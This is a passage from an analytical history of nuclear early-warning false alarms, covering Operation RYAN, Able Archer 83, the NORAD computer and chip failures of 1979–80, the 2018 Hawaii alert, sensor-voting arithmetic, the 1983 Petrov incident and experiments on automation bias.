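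The most important disagreement is about how close Russia came to launching its own missiles. Forden claims that for a few moments Russia was "poised" to launch a full-scale nuclear attack. But he also argues that Yeltsin's display must have shown no massive attack, because Russian satellites were still watching the American missile fields around the clock. These claims are hard to reconcile. Forden infers the second from the satellites' coverage, not from a record of what Yeltsin saw, but the first has even less support. The evidence shows that an alert reached the president, but not that he or his advisers came close to ordering a launch.

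Russian planners thought the United States might explode one warhead high in the atmosphere, using its electromagnetic pulse to blind Russian radars before the main attack. A single rocket flying away from Russia ought to have been good evidence against an attack, but it fitted this theory because a missile sent to blind the radars might well follow such a path. In *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Barrett suggests that fear of such a pulse explains why a single rocket received such high-level attention. A news agency wrongly reported that Russian forces had shot down a combat missile. Hours after everyone knew the report was false, unnamed sources in the Russian defence ministry were still saying that it was "too soon to tell" whether the launch was meant to test Russia's radars.

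The Clinton administration later proposed a joint centre in Moscow where Russia and the United States would share early-warning data. Forden was unimpressed by the plan and reports that American defence officials familiar with it admitted that, in 1995, such a centre would only have helped to pass on the launch notice.

### Operation RYAN

The Soviet Union had already built a warning effort around an adversary's intentions. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, announced Operation RYAN, named after the Russian initials for a nuclear missile attack. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence would watch Western countries for signs that they were preparing a surprise attack. Satellites and radars could detect a missile only after launch, but RYAN was supposed to give notice days or weeks earlier.

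Much of what the public knows about it comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence. He and the historian Christopher Andrew published many of the KGB's orders in *Instructions from the Centre* (1991). In February 1983 the KGB told its London office to count the lit windows and parked cars at government buildings outside working hours, and to watch the movements of senior officials. It also asked about blood-donor centres and the price they paid for blood, apparently unaware that British donors are not paid. A 1984 catalogue in the files of the Stasi, the East German security service, lists 292 indicators covering politics, the armed forces, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy.

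A government planning a nuclear war probably would keep officials at work late and stock up on blood. But office lights also stay on at night because of cleaners and budget deadlines, and a list of such signs is of little use unless someone also knows how often they appear in peacetime.

The KGB also used a computer model to compare the overall power of the two countries. The best account is in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The model combined about 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors to score Soviet power relative to American power, which was set at 100. The KGB's experts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60, preferably 70, and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

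This score measured strength, but its users treated it as a measure of danger. That makes sense only if the United States would attack whenever it was far enough ahead. If the Soviet economy stagnated, the score would fall and an attack would seem closer, even if nothing had changed in Washington. More accurate data on the 40,000 factors would not have corrected this, because the mistake was the assumed link between power and intention.

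The way the KGB collected reports made matters worse. According to Andrew and Gordievsky, officers in London were more sceptical about an attack than their superiors in Moscow, but they didn't want to risk their careers by saying so. They sent the alarming details that headquarters had asked for. Headquarters took these reports as grounds for concern and asked for more, even though its own requests had prompted them.

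Treating related warning signs as independent can greatly exaggerate the chance of an attack, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a sign such as lit windows appears on half of all nights when a government is preparing for war and on a quarter of nights in peacetime. Seeing it doubles the odds of an attack. An analyst who sees ten such signs and treats them as independent will double the odds ten times, multiplying them by about 1,000. A chance of 1 in 10,000 then appears to rise to about 9%. But if all ten signs have one harmless cause, such as a military exercise that keeps many officials at work, they are little stronger evidence than a single sign, and the chance is only about 1 in 5,000.

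Selective reporting adds to the error. If each of 292 indicators has a 5% chance of appearing in an ordinary fortnight, about 15 will appear every fortnight even when no attack is being prepared. Someone in Moscow who reads only about those 15, and not about the 277 that did not appear, will always seem to have plenty of evidence of an attack.

RYAN's error was harder to correct than the one at Thule. Once engineers knew that the moon could set off the alarm, they could filter out its echoes and test the change at the next moonrise. The belief that an enemy is secretly planning an attack can't be tested that way. Signs of preparation seem to confirm it, but so can their absence, since a competent enemy would hide them, and even a peaceful gesture can look like part of the deception.

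Soviet leaders also had good reason to fear missing a real attack. In 1941 Stalin dismissed repeated warnings of a German invasion, partly because he thought Hitler would not attack the Soviet Union while still fighting Britain. He too was wrong about an adversary's intentions, and his error led to one of the most damaging missed warnings in history. RYAN's designers were trying to avoid another 1941, so a system that discounted every ambiguous sign would have been little use to them.

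### The dispute over Able Archer 83

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, a command-post exercise in which staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in a war with the Warsaw Pact. Such exercises are meant to be realistic, so they can produce many of the signals that would precede a real attack. Soviet planners had long worried that NATO might use an exercise as cover for an attack.

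Relations were already poor. In June, Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, had warned the American envoy Averell Harriman that the two countries were approaching a "red line" of nuclear war through miscalculation, according to Harriman's notes, which the National Security Archive (2013) published. In September the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, and later that month its new satellites gave a false warning of American missiles. The United States was also about to deploy new nuclear missiles in Western Europe. Andropov's warning may therefore have been sincere, an attempt to stop the deployment, or both.

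NATO had run Able Archer in earlier years, but the 1983 version differed in ways that would have worried anyone who expected it to resemble the last one. *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013) identifies at least four new elements. In the exercises leading up to it, 170 flights carried 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence. Commanders moved from their permanent war headquarters to an alternate one, and staff tried out new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Some participants also mistakenly called B-52 flights nuclear "strikes".

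Andrew and Gordievsky report that during the exercise the KGB sent an urgent telegram to its offices in Western Europe about an alert at American bases. No such alert had taken place. The Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found that the Soviet military had also put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the chief intelligence officer of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed the unusual activity and advised against raising American readiness in response. The board thought he had made the right decision but had been lucky, since he did not know how worried the Soviet side might be.

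The board had little doubt that the exercise had genuinely worried the Soviets, but found it hard to gauge how much. It concluded that the United States might have inadvertently placed relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The board's findings contradicted an American intelligence estimate of May 1984, which held that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. The government released the board's report in 2015, and it has influenced many later accounts. Barrett, for example, cites newly declassified documents to argue that Soviet leaders for a time wrongly believed Able Archer was cover for a nuclear strike. He calls it a one-sided crisis, meaning that only one side perceived it.

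The historian Simon Miles rejects this account in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). Using records from the Warsaw Pact countries, he argues that RYAN was still largely under development in 1983 and could not have pushed the leadership towards war. Eastern intelligence services had followed Able Archer in previous years and knew it was an exercise. Miles finds no sign in the archives that Soviet leaders believed an attack was imminent.

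Both sides have gaps in their evidence. The board relied on intelligence reports, and Gordievsky, who did much to make the story known, was in London and could not observe the leaders' deliberations. An air force may also put planes on alert during a rival's exercise as a precaution, without expecting war. Miles's strongest evidence is an absence of documents, and important Soviet military and KGB files are still closed. On balance, the records support a local military alert and an intelligence service inclined to report bad news, but they don't establish that the men who could have ordered a nuclear strike thought one was coming.

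American intelligence agencies, in turn, had to decide whether signs of Soviet alarm reflected real fear or propaganda, and they remained divided. President Reagan weighed the "rather stunning array of indicators" that they had reported. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that he wondered whether the Soviets were scared of the United States and saw it as a threat, and that he wanted to explore this with them face to face.

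Talking can correct a wrong belief about an adversary's intentions only if each side trusts what the other says. Forden's other objection to the joint warning centre in Moscow was that Russia would never believe the United States would report a launch if the attack were real. Russian leaders would be least likely to believe American reassurance during a crisis, which is when they would most need it.

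## False warnings produced inside the system

On four days between November 1979 and June 1980, American command posts displayed a Soviet missile attack although no sensor had detected anything. These false warnings originated in NORAD's own computers and communications equipment, whereas those involving the moon, the sun and the Norwegian rocket began with radars detecting something real.

### A simulated attack on live screens, November 1979

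Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, according to Forden, screens at Cheyenne Mountain, the Pentagon and Fort Ritchie showed a massive Soviet strike on American command posts and nuclear forces. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles shown at 1,400.

At the time, NORAD was testing its new 427M computer system with software that simulated a Soviet attack. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that for three minutes the test data went to the operational side of the system, which passed it on to the other command posts as a warning.

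Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, and the story is still repeated. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that a technician mistakenly inserted a training tape. Official documents from the time describe a test. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), a briefing for American diplomats at NATO, mentions a "test tape", and a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to the Pentagon the following June attributes the alarm to a "test scenario". The National Security Archive calls the wrong-tape version a distortion.

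The difference matters because a test leaking onto live screens suggests a badly designed system rather than one person carelessly using the wrong tape. Nobody established exactly how it happened. In March 1980 NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, reported that four months of investigation had failed to reproduce the failure. In his letter, published by the National Security Archive, he identified the device involved as the Message Generator Recorder and left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

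A test attack has to look like a real one to be useful. The simulated missiles came in plausible numbers and headed for plausible targets. They also appeared at several command posts at once, so the fault did not look local. Only the sensors showed no sign of them. NORAD's staff contacted the radar sites, whose crews were not seeing an attack.

By then, ten fighters had taken off in response to the warning. So had the national airborne command post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, although neither the President nor the Secretary of Defense was on board. Wright adds that bomber crews went to their planes, and Forden reports that the control centres for the Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning.

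Accounts of how long the alarm lasted differ slightly. The State Department told NATO allies that every command had identified the data as false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation gives eight minutes before NORAD declared that no attack was under way. One of the National Security Archive's headings says that after eight minutes NORAD concluded an attack *was* under way, but this doesn't fit the other accounts. The six-minute figure comes from a telegram meant to reassure allies. According to the National Security Archive, that telegram wrongly claimed that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert.

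In *Oral Message by L. I. Brezhnev to President Carter*, the Soviet leader said that news of the alarm should cause any head of state "extreme anxiety". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought this reasonable. In a memo published by the National Security Archive, he asked whether Americans wouldn't also worry if they learned that a false alert had sent up a dozen Soviet planes. He added that such alerts were not rare and that the "complacency" about handling them disturbed him.

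### The message that always contained a missile count

The alarms of 1980 came from a message that NORAD sent continuously to the other command posts so that they would notice at once if a telephone circuit failed. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. Hart and Goldwater explain that a device called a multiplexer put the results of NORAD's analysis into this format and sent them out.

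An integrated circuit in the multiplexer then began to fail, randomly replacing some zeros with 2s, so different command posts received different numbers at different times. A count of 000 could become 002 or 200, and 0000 could become 2020. The routine message differed from a report of nuclear attack only in its digits, so a single wrong digit was enough to turn it into an attack report.

NORAD couldn't see the mistake because its own screens received their data by another route, as Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). Screens at SAC could show 200 missiles while those at NORAD, the apparent source of the report, showed none.

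The first false display came on 28 May and lasted about six seconds. SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles, and the alternate command centre at Fort Ritchie showed 9,000. Nobody took any action beyond starting a technical investigation.

The second, on 3 June, began at about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time and lasted more than half an hour. The timeline below combines Brown's memo, Hart and Goldwater's account, and a NORAD chronology, Budura (1980), *3/6 June False Indications*. Their clock times don't match, so the timeline shows minutes since the first false display, some of them approximate.

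| Minutes | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. SAC calls NORAD, which has no sign of a launch. |
| 2 | SAC's duty controller sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. |
| 3–5 | SAC's screen clears, and NORAD again reports nothing from the sensors. The crews shut down their engines but stay on board. |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles. |
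| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles. |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a Missile Display Conference, the lowest of the three levels. Soon afterwards a display shows 220 land-based missiles, all of which have supposedly landed already. |
| 15 | NORAD judges the information false. |
| 24 | The duty officer raises the call to a Threat Assessment Conference. |
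| 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off. |
| 28–29 | Atlantic Command mistakenly reports signs of submarine-launched missiles. NORAD issues a final denial. |
| 32 | The Pentagon ends the conference. |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert. |

The national airborne command post near Washington had also taxied into position for take-off. By then the first false missiles had vanished from the Pentagon's screens, so the senior watch officer told its crew to wait.

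According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't build up as they would in a real attack, and the posts were receiving different numbers. The simulated attack in November had been coherent and had appeared in several places at once, so officers had only the lack of sensor detections to suggest that it was false.

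It is harder to explain why the duty officer called a higher-level conference about nine minutes after NORAD had judged the data false. Hart and Goldwater say the conference was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a Threat Assessment Conference also set off precautions at other commands, including launching the Pacific command aircraft, which had stayed on the ground after the original alarm. The sources disagree on whether it took off just before or just after NORAD's final denial. It stayed up for several hours, according to the National Security Archive.

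After the incident NORAD installed a software trap to catch the error if it recurred. To find the cause, its engineers restored the computer configuration used on 3 June and tried to reproduce the fault. They succeeded on the afternoon of 6 June, but the lines to the other command posts were still live. SAC's screen showed 2,000 land-based missiles, Fort Ritchie's showed 2,020 and the Pentagon's showed six. The trap did not stop the messages, and SAC's crews again started their engines.

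People handled this repeat better. The Pentagon convened a Missile Display Conference after about two minutes and ended it two minutes later, once NORAD said it had no confidence in the warning. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, records that the incident stayed below the level of a Threat Assessment Conference, so GAO was probably wrong to list one for 6 June. Stray numbers kept appearing for about ten minutes after the conference ended, and SAC did not end its alert until 17 minutes after the first false display.

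### What the chip does not explain

The Pentagon traced the alarms to a chip that cost 46 cents. This explanation is mostly convincing because nearly all the false counts consist of 2s and zeros. In the usual binary codes for digits, 2 differs from 0 by a single bit, so a fault in one bit would produce this pattern.

Replacing zeros with 2s can't explain two of the numbers, the six missiles displayed at the Pentagon on 6 June and the 9,000 displayed at Fort Ritchie on 28 May. In the same binary codes, 6 and 9 each differ from 0 by two bits, but not the same two. The chip may have failed in more than one way, or another fault may have been involved. Brown's memo lists both numbers but still attributes every false display to random 2s.

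No one established why the chip failed. Investigators found silver tarnish on its pins, but four separate analyses, listed by Hart and Goldwater, ruled that out as the cause. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests. Engineers had reproduced the false displays once, on 6 June, which gave them good reason to suspect this part of the system, but the evidence that the chip itself was at fault was weaker than its fame suggests.

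### Brzezinski's 3 a.m. phone call

The best-known story about these alarms may combine two of them. Robert Gates, who worked on the National Security Council staff and later ran the CIA, retold it in his memoirs as he had heard it from Brzezinski. Odom phoned Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski asked him to confirm the launch, and Odom called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, since he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. A minute before he meant to call the President, Odom phoned again and said the other warning systems showed no missiles.

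Gates blames exercise tapes, which suggests the call came on 9 November 1979, the date the National Security Archive gives. But if Forden is right, that day's alarm came shortly before 9 a.m. The alarm of 3 June 1980 fits the call much better, because it began before 2:30 a.m. and the count jumped from about 200 to about 2,000. Odom also monitored that night's conference, which he called "eerie" in a note quoted by the National Security Archive.

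Brzezinski probably did get an alarming call at night, but his story combines the cause of the November alarm with the hour and numbers of the June one. It may also mix in Odom's own four o'clock call in October 1979, about the missile reported off Oregon. The only source for the detail that Brzezinski was one minute from calling the President is his own memory, as Gates passed it on.

### The inquiries and their disagreement

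Shortly after the second June alarm, Odom urged Brzezinski in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* to set up an outside commission at once, because he didn't think the Joint Chiefs and SAC should review the problem alone. He suggested James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, to lead it, partly because this would keep Schlesinger from criticising the administration over the summer.

In a private memo on 7 June, Brown told Carter that the failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation "very serious". He also worried that repeated false alarms might cause people to ignore a real one, but he wanted to pursue the repairs "with a minimum of publicity". A week later, Brown (1980) was much more confident in the suggested answers to journalists' questions in *False Missile Alerts*. He wrote that human safeguards would catch every false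 alert, whatever its cause, and that there was no chance that anyone would take an irreversible step because of ambiguous computer data.

Hart and Goldwater reported to the Senate in October 1980 that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June, and that the system had in a real sense worked, since people had corrected the machines' mistakes. They also defended Strategic Air Command for starting its bombers' engines, because bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape an attack and starting the engines does not commit anyone to a retaliatory mission.

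The senators were more critical of how the Air Force ran the system. Four of its commands shared responsibility for the equipment, and an upgrade typically took five to seven years. The senators blamed federal purchasing rules, which required the Pentagon to buy missile-warning computers the same way it bought payroll computers. They wanted the warning system exempted.

GAO examined this claim in 1981 and rejected it. Buying the 427M computers had taken 34 months, which was normal, but GAO expected putting them into service to take another 121 months instead of the typical 30. It blamed divided management and the fact that the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had ordered NORAD to use a standard military computer unsuited to handling data as they arrived. The system had grown to 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions. In testimony the same month, GAO said the Air Force had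 accepted this deficient system in September 1979, two months before the simulated attack appeared on live screens.

GAO wrote the report for Congressman Jack Brooks, and it found that the purchasing law named after him was not to blame. But the report gives a specific breakdown of how the time was spent, and the senators offered nothing comparable to support their view.

NORAD's officers had foreseen the danger of testing on the live system. According to the National Security Archive, they told Hart that their request for a separate test computer was refused for lack of funds. After the November alarm, the Air Force found $16 million for a test centre in Colorado Springs, outside the mountain. The centre began limited operation at the end of September 1980, after engineers had already reproduced the June fault on the operational equipment.

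### What the engineers changed

The simplest repair was to change the line-check message. NORAD replaced the blank attack warnings with an ordinary communications test that had no field for a number of missiles, so a corrupted message would look like a broken test rather than an attack.

NORAD also added a cyclic redundancy check, a standard way of detecting errors in transmitted data. The sending computer calculates a short number from the contents of the message and attaches it. The receiving computer repeats the calculation, and if the two numbers differ, the message changed on the way. A randomly scrambled message would pass a 16-bit check about once in 65,000 times.

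Such a check catches an error only if the computer calculates the check number before the error occurs. If the multiplexer had changed 000 to 200 before calculating the check number, the message would have passed the check at the other end. NORAD's engineers therefore also wrote programs that followed each message through its whole preparation to confirm that the output matched the input.

A new screen let NORAD's staff see what they were sending to everyone else, and an alarm sounded whenever a real warning message went out. GAO reports that NORAD's commander also had to release all outgoing warnings. The command posts kept a voice line open so that officers could quickly compare what they were seeing. Technicians audited more than 3,000 wires and corrected the wiring errors they found.

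SAC also changed its rules. Before June, its duty officer had to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's report with data directly from the sensors. This check would have prevented the engine starts on both days in June. It would also take some time in a real attack, especially if the direct lines had failed.

Another repair involved a similar trade-off. NORAD temporarily switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, so the old fault could not recur there. But the Department of Defense acknowledged that the backup lacked some of the displays that officers used to assess an attack in detail.

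The repairs dealt with the faults engineers had found, but in 1985 GAO told Congress that false events were still occurring. The computers at NORAD and the other command posts also processed data differently, and the software remained hard to change.

### Hawaii, 13 January 2018

On a Saturday morning in January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. It told people to take shelter immediately and said this was not a drill. The message was easy to believe because North Korea had tested long-range missiles the year before and Hawaii had recently resumed testing its attack sirens.

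The false warning originated in a drill and involved no sensor. The US Federal Communications Commission found that a supervisor at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency had decided to run the drill unannounced during a change of shift. He telephoned the incoming staff, pretending to be from the military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise" repeated three times, but it also contained the sentence "This is not a drill". One officer later said he had missed the word "exercise" and believed the attack was real, although his colleagues understood it was a drill.

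The officer selected the live alert and clicked yes when the software prompted him to confirm. Nobody else had to approve the message. The confirmation step couldn't have caught his mistake, because he meant to send the alert. The agency first blamed a slip of the mouse, which that step would have caught.

The alert went out at 8:07 a.m. Within about three minutes, the head of the state's National Guard had confirmed with Pacific Command that there had been no launch. At 8:12 the agency cancelled the alert, which stopped the system from sending it to more phones but didn't tell people who had already received it that it was false. The agency posted a correction on social media at 8:20. It had no prepared message for withdrawing an alert through the system that had sent it, so staff had to write one and work out how they were allowed to send it. A correction reached phones at 8:45, 38 minutes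 after the warning.

Officials therefore knew the alarm was false about 35 minutes before most of the public did. The agency had designed a fast way to start an alarm but no way to end one. It later required a second person to approve both tests and live alerts, and it prepared a false-alarm message in advance. SAC had better procedures for ending an alarm in 1980, because its commanders could order crews to shut down their engines over the same channels they had used to order the engines started.

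### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are interactively complex, meaning that small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators can't understand at the time. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that each step follows quickly from the last and leaves little chance to intervene. Perrow called these accidents "normal", even if they are rare, because they result from how the system is built.

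The alarms of June 1980 fit the first property very well, because four reasonable decisions combined to cause them. The lines were checked continuously to guard against a dead line, and the checks used the real message format so that they tested the whole path. NORAD's screens had a separate source of data, and SAC's rule was to act on any warning. When one chip failed, the checks produced false warnings that sent bomber crews running to their aircraft while the staff at NORAD could see nothing wrong.

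Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley took a more hopeful view. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity companies, and found that some organisations ran dangerous technology for long periods with remarkably few serious accidents. They attributed this to leaders who put safety first, backups for equipment and people, constant training, authority for junior staff to act on what they see, and a habit of learning from mistakes.

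The same record contains some evidence for this view. Trained officers recognised every false attack as false. NORAD launched fighters in November but not in June, and the Pentagon dealt with the second June alarm much faster than the first. GAO considered the November and June failures preventable, and NORAD took steps to prevent them from recurring.

Perrow could accept that engineers can always prevent the last accident from recurring once they know its cause. He claimed that a different combination of failures would eventually cause another. He would have expected the continued false events that GAO reported in 1985. But his theory is hard to refute, because any accident counts in its favour and a period without accidents may just be luck.

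In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. He concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better, even though nuclear forces had generous budgets, strict discipline and strong reasons to avoid mistakes, which seemed to favour the optimists. Like Perrow, he thought backups could add to the complexity that causes accidents. He also argued that organisations learn poorly from accidents when the lessons would embarrass them.

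According to the National Security Archive, Sagan criticised officials for blaming the alarms of 1979 and 1980 on a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape, while saying much less about the design that had let such small errors spread so far. He also pointed out that the officers had been lucky. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or if relations had been in acute crisis, the officers might not have had silent sensors to show that the alarms were false.

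The evidence on learning supports Sagan, though not completely. The Air Force paid for a separate test computer only after an accident that its own officers had warned about, and the State Department gave NATO a false explanation for the fighters. But Brown told Carter plainly how bad the problem was, and the engineers redesigned the message as well as replacing the chip.

A missile-warning centre may also be unable to become reliable in the way an aircraft carrier does. A carrier's crew lands aircraft day after day and soon finds out when something is going wrong. NORAD's staff had plenty of practice at dismissing harmless events, but they never experienced a real attack from which they could learn what they might be missing.

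Perrow's second property, tight coupling, applied to only part of the American system. A false number could travel from NORAD to a bomber base in about two minutes, but any further step required more human orders, which left time for sensor data to show that the computer was wrong. Hawaii's system had no such delay, because one officer's click was enough to send the warning to the public.

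## Checking an alarm: independent sensors, human judgement and AI analysis

After sending a false alert in 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency required a second person to approve every warning. A second check is one of the oldest safeguards in early warning, but it helps only if the second person or sensor is unlikely to repeat the first one's mistake.

### Satellites and radars

The United States and the Soviet Union both paired infrared satellites, which detect a missile's heat, with ground radars, which track its body. The motors of an intercontinental missile burn for only a few minutes, and once they stop, a satellite can detect little. A radar cannot detect the missile until it rises above the horizon, but it can then track the missile and estimate where it will land.

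Radars and infrared sensors are fooled by different things. The moon, falling debris and solar radio noise have all fooled radars, but none of them looks like a rocket motor burning over a missile field. Sunlight reflected off clouds can look like a motor to an infrared sensor, but a cloud doesn't produce the radar track of a warhead. If both sensors report an object on the same path, it is very probably a missile, though it may not be an attack, as the Soviet exercise of March 1980 showed.

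Waiting for radar to confirm an alarm takes time, and in Marsh's model of a submarine attack the confirmation can arrive too late to act on. Radars can also be jammed or destroyed, so if both sensors had to agree, an attacker could suppress the alarm by disabling either one.

### The arithmetic of voting

A system with several sensors needs a rule for combining their reports. Suppose it has three sensors, each of which gives a false alarm for 1 in 10 harmless but ambiguous events and detects 9 in 10 real attacks. Suppose their errors are also independent, so an error by one sensor doesn't make errors by the others more likely.

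If any one sensor can raise the alarm, the system avoids a false alarm only when all three stay silent. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, so the chance of a false alarm is 27.1%. If two must agree, there are three ways for exactly two to misfire, each with a chance of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.9%, for a total of 2.7%. Adding the 0.1% chance that all three misfire gives 2.8%. The detection rates come from the same calculations, with each sensor's 1 in 10 chance of misfiring replaced by its 9 in 10 chance of detecting a real threat.

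| Rule | False alarms on harmless events | Real attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor | 27.1% | 99.9% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 72.9% |

Two-of-three voting produces fewer false alarms and detects more attacks than a single sensor, which would give 10% false alarms and 90% detection. Bruce Blair described a similar two-of-three rule at NORAD. Requiring all three sensors to agree nearly eliminates false alarms, but the system then misses more than a quarter of real attacks.

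These figures depend heavily on the sensors' errors being independent. A common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once, violates that assumption. If a shared fault makes all three sensors report an attack in 2% of harmless events, and they err independently as before in the other 98%, the false-alarm rate under each rule is 2% plus 98% of the earlier figure.

| Rule | False alarms without the shared fault | False alarms with it |
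|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.1% |

No voting rule can bring the false-alarm rate below 2%, because the shared fault makes all the sensors report an attack together. If ten sensors all had to agree, the system would still give false alarms on 2% of harmless events, and it would miss about two-thirds of real attacks.

The shared fault also makes agreement much weaker evidence. A unanimous report is 729 times as likely in an attack as in a harmless event without the fault, but only about 35 times as likely with it. If 1 ambiguous event in 10,000 were an attack, a unanimous report would raise the chance of an attack to 6.8% without the fault but to only 0.35% with it.

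Engineers can measure how often each sensor fails on its own, but a fault that affects all of them may go unnoticed until it causes a false alarm or a missed attack. Sensors with different physics can still share a communications line, a processing centre or a mistaken assumption about what an attack looks like. A shared communications problem contributed to the false Carson City alert, and the simulated attack of November 1979 reached several command posts through NORAD. Removing a shared part can help more than adding another sensor.

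### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in the Serpukhov-15 command centre near Moscow, where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on a 12-hour shift. The centre's computer analysed data from Oko, the Soviet Union's new satellite system for detecting American missile launches. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) reports that a panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH" and the computer rated the report's reliability as high. The system then reported four more missiles, the warning changed to "MISSILE ATTACK", and Petrov's team began to panic.

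The launch reports were caused by reflected sunlight. Oko's designers had placed its satellites in elongated orbits, from which they viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, near the edge of the Earth's disc, so that a rocket's exhaust would stand out against black space instead of bright clouds. Forden explains that just after the autumn equinox the sun, a satellite and the missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight towards the sensor. The computer classified the reflections as rocket motors. All five launch reports came from one satellite and had the same optical cause, so the later reports did not strengthen the evidence of an attack.

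Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alarm. His training had taught him to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack, not five. Neither the telescopes nor the radars confirmed a launch. Physics Today reports that he also mistrusted the satellite technology and considered ground radar more reliable. The lack of a radar detection was weak evidence at first, because the missiles would not have come into the radar's view until several minutes later, but it became stronger evidence as those minutes passed.

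According to RFE/RL, his orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, although he wasn't certain.

Petrov's argument from the number of missiles was good Bayesian reasoning. If 1 real attack in 100 would begin with only five missiles, while a faulty satellite could easily show five, the small number lowers the odds of an attack up to a hundredfold. But the argument also depended on a threat model in which a first strike would be large. By the same reasoning, an officer would have dismissed a single missile fired by accident, and would have found the simulated attack on American screens in 1979 more believable because it showed 1,400 missiles. In 1995, Russian planners feared the kind of small first strike that Petrov had been trained to discount.

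Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, doubts the many accounts that credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. He told Korducki that nobody would have launched anything on that information. Petrov monitored data several levels below the people who could order a strike, and he could neither authorise a launch nor block one. The alert also went automatically to higher command centres, the general staff and the national leadership, whatever Petrov reported.

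Podvig also writes that the leaders would first have had to issue a preliminary command, which only allowed the system to transmit a launch order. They would have ordered the launch itself only after direct evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. False alarms were fairly common, and the military had procedures for checking them.

Russia's mission to the United Nations made a similar argument in 2006, when Petrov was about to receive an award in New York. It said that neither country could consider using nuclear weapons based on a single source of data, and that satellites, radars and intelligence would all have to support the decision. Podvig gives a more detailed account and doesn't have a government's obvious interest in making this argument.

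These procedures had never faced a real test, though, and the alarm came less than four weeks after the Soviet Union shot down the Korean airliner. If Petrov had confirmed the attack, his superiors would have had a satellite report endorsed by a trained officer, and only minutes to wait for the radars. The radars would probably still have shown that no missiles were coming, so Petrov's decision more likely spared the leadership a frightening few minutes than prevented a war by itself. Podvig still thinks it took courage, because the Soviet military was proud of its computers and didn't encourage junior officers to overrule them.

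### Experiments on trust in machines

Petrov was judging a new system that he had reasons to doubt. An officer who has worked for years with a more reliable one may be less sceptical. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it (an error of omission).

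People have died both when operators trusted an automated system and when they overruled one. In 2003, errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

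*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on military automation bias, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

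People with a middling level of knowledge and experience of AI relied on it most. Their estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. These differences are modest, and changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, since the AI was sometimes right. The researchers couldn't assign people their background in AI, so something else about the most experienced participants may explain why they changed their answers less often.

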